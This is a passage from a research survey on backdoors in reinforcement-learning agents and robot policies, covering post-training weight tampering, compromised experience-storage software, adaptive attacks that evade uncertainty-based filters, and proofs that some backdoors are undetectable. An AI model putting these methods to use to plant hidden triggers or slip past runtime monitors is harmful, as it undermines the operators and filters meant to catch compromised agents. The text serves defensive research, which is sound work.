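Most research assumes the attacker controls the training run. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) studies two attackers with less access.

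The InfrectroRL attack alters the weights of a policy that has already been trained. An attacker could do this, for example, before re-uploading the policy to a public repository under a similar name. The attack needs no training data and takes minutes of computing time instead of hours or days. In six Atari games, the altered agents took the attacker's chosen action on at least 99% of triggered steps and kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance when the trigger was absent.

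The researchers then applied *SHINE* and *BIRD* to three of these games. The table compares the resulting scores with those of agents that *TrojDRL* had backdoored during training. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Defence and attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SHINE*, *TrojDRL* | 20.9 | 330.0 | 545.0 |
| *SHINE*, InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190.0 |
| *BIRD*, *TrojDRL* | 20.0 | 275.0 | 548.0 |
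| *BIRD*, InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Both defences worked against *TrojDRL*, but neither restored normal play against the altered weights. Vyas and colleagues attribute this failure to the defences' focus on finding triggers in the observations.

The other attack, TrojanentRL, compromises the software that stores the agent's experience during training. Any agent trained with this software acquires the backdoor, even if the user changes the network and retrains from new weights. Vyas and colleagues conclude that no retraining defence can remove it. They assume that the defender retrains with the same compromised software, and they did not test *SHINE* or *BIRD* against this attack. A defender who obtained the training software independently might avoid the problem.

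A runtime filter checks the agent's actions, so in principle it matters little how the backdoor got there, as the results on hard-coded backdoors suggest. Vyas and colleagues recommend runtime anomaly detection, integrity checks and records of each model's origin, but they did not test a runtime filter against either attack.

When installing a filter, the operator needs to confirm that the deployed file is identical to the one used for calibration, since someone could replace it in between. A cryptographic checksum can confirm the match, but it cannot show that the original file was clean.

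Vyas and colleagues include the code that prepares observations among the components an attacker could corrupt. If the agent and the filter both receive their observations through this code, corrupting it could mislead both. The filter is safer if it has its own sensor readings and separately obtained software.

### Attackers who know the filter

An adaptive attacker designs a backdoor to avoid a particular filter, which the attackers in the tests so far did not do. Guo and Huang tested two adaptive strategies against *PolicyGuard*.

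The first test used You Shall Not Pass and the humanoid version of Run to Goal. The attacker had access to the defender's Gaussian process and adjusted the harmful actions until their uncertainty matched that of normal play. The trigger had no effect at the usual poisoning rate of 20% of the training data, or at rates up to 40%. At higher rates the attack began to work, but the agent won far fewer games without the trigger, and the uncertainty of triggered steps rose well above normal. One likely reason for these results is that a network has difficulty learning to switch between two nearly identical behaviours.

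In Breakout, the attacker looked for a patch that kept the model's uncertainty low. Guo and Huang refitted the model before testing the new backdoor, and the refitted model's AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for an ordinary patch. They suggest that the drop was small because the patch was too closely matched to the original model and because the harmful actions soon led to unfamiliar observations. If the first reason is right, refitting would offer less protection against an attacker who expected it.

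These results are encouraging, but they do not show that *PolicyGuard* is robust. A robust filter has to withstand every feasible attack, and each test covers only one strategy. The filter's designers also chose the attacks and tried them on three games in total. A real attacker could keep trying other strategies if the first one failed.

How safe a detector looks also depends on the environments it is tested in. In Kazari and colleagues' foraging task, an adaptive attacker did full damage and usually escaped detection. If they had left out that task, their detector would have looked much safer than it was.

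*TrustVLA* reports a smaller adaptive test, on two *BadVLA* policies trained with an extra penalty that pushed the network's internal activity on triggered images towards its clean pattern. Without the filter, the trigger still made every run fail. The filter detected all 50 triggered runs for each policy and raised no false alarms in 50 clean runs. The penalty evidently hid very little, and the result does not show what a stronger penalty would do.

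The *TrustVLA* paper accordingly does not claim robustness against adaptive attackers. It argues that such an attacker would have to meet four competing requirements at once:

- The suspicion score stays in its normal range.
- Hiding any small region of the image has little effect on the score.
- The robot still performs well without the trigger.
- The trigger still makes the robot fail.

The paper treats an attacker who manages this as a boundary case, where the filter should try to detect the problem and halt safely, but recovery isn't guaranteed. Avoiding detection may be easier than it appears from the list, however. In *TMT*'s later comparison, *TrustVLA* failed to detect the attack in most runs with GoBA and *DropVLA*, although neither was designed to evade it.

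An attacker who can set off the alarm at will can also use the safe halt to stop the robot, which may be all they want.

Yu and colleagues leave the study of attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work. *BehaviorGuard* may be easier to evade than *PolicyGuard* because its score does not use the observation.

### What undetectable backdoors rule out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves limits on whole classes of tests, whereas testing one attack at a time cannot show that a defence will withstand the next. Its main example is a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. Using only queries, the bank cannot feasibly find even one input on which this classifier differs from an honest one.

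The proofs concern classifiers, but a similar backdoor in an agent would defeat several defences described earlier. A search for triggers before deployment, as in *Plan2Cleanse*, would have to forge a digital signature to succeed. A list of past triggers would be little use, because each new input needs its own signature. Further training might not help either, because the paper with the proofs also shows how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of training.

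Even the weights and training data do not reveal the paper's second type of backdoor, but the proofs for it cover only certain networks with a single hidden layer. The same small change activates this backdoor on every input, so a defender who captured one triggered input might be able to recognise later ones.

These results mean that inspection cannot, in general, show that a policy from an untrusted supplier is clean. A runtime filter has an easier task because the attacker must eventually present the trigger, and the agent must then act differently to do harm. A backdoor that is undetectable through queries also leaves the agent's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so clean recordings should provide an accurate baseline. Detection is still not guaranteed, because Christiano and colleagues proved that for sufficiently complex functions, no efficient detector can recognise a trigger even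 when given one.

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The 2022 paper analyses a method that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change made by the trigger, the original and triggered inputs give nearly the same average. However, more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger. The method also assumes that the correct output varies smoothly with the input, which is false where a small difference in the input requires a different action, such as at the edge of the lava in LavaWorld.

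*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove or weaken even an undetectable backdoor using only queries. The methods draw on random self-reducibility, the property that a problem's answer for one input can be computed from its answers for random inputs.

Suppose the correct output for a number $x$ from 0 to 100 is $f(x)$, the remainder when $3x$ is divided by 101. For any random number $r$ in the same range,

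$$
f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r),
$$

where all sums and differences wrap around at 101. The defender asks the model for the two values on the right and never has to submit $x$ itself. Each query, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers. If the model gives a wrong answer only at the trigger, the combined answer at the trigger is wrong at most 2% of the time, instead of always.

This approach depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control. The best joystick action in Breakout has no obvious structure of this kind, so it is unclear how the approach would apply to most agents.

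Constraints on actions do not depend on detecting a backdoor. The water-tank shield keeps its guarantee even if the policy contains a well-hidden backdoor, provided the shield has an accurate model of the tank and its own reliable measurement of the water level. The attacker can then cause only harm that the shield's rules allow.
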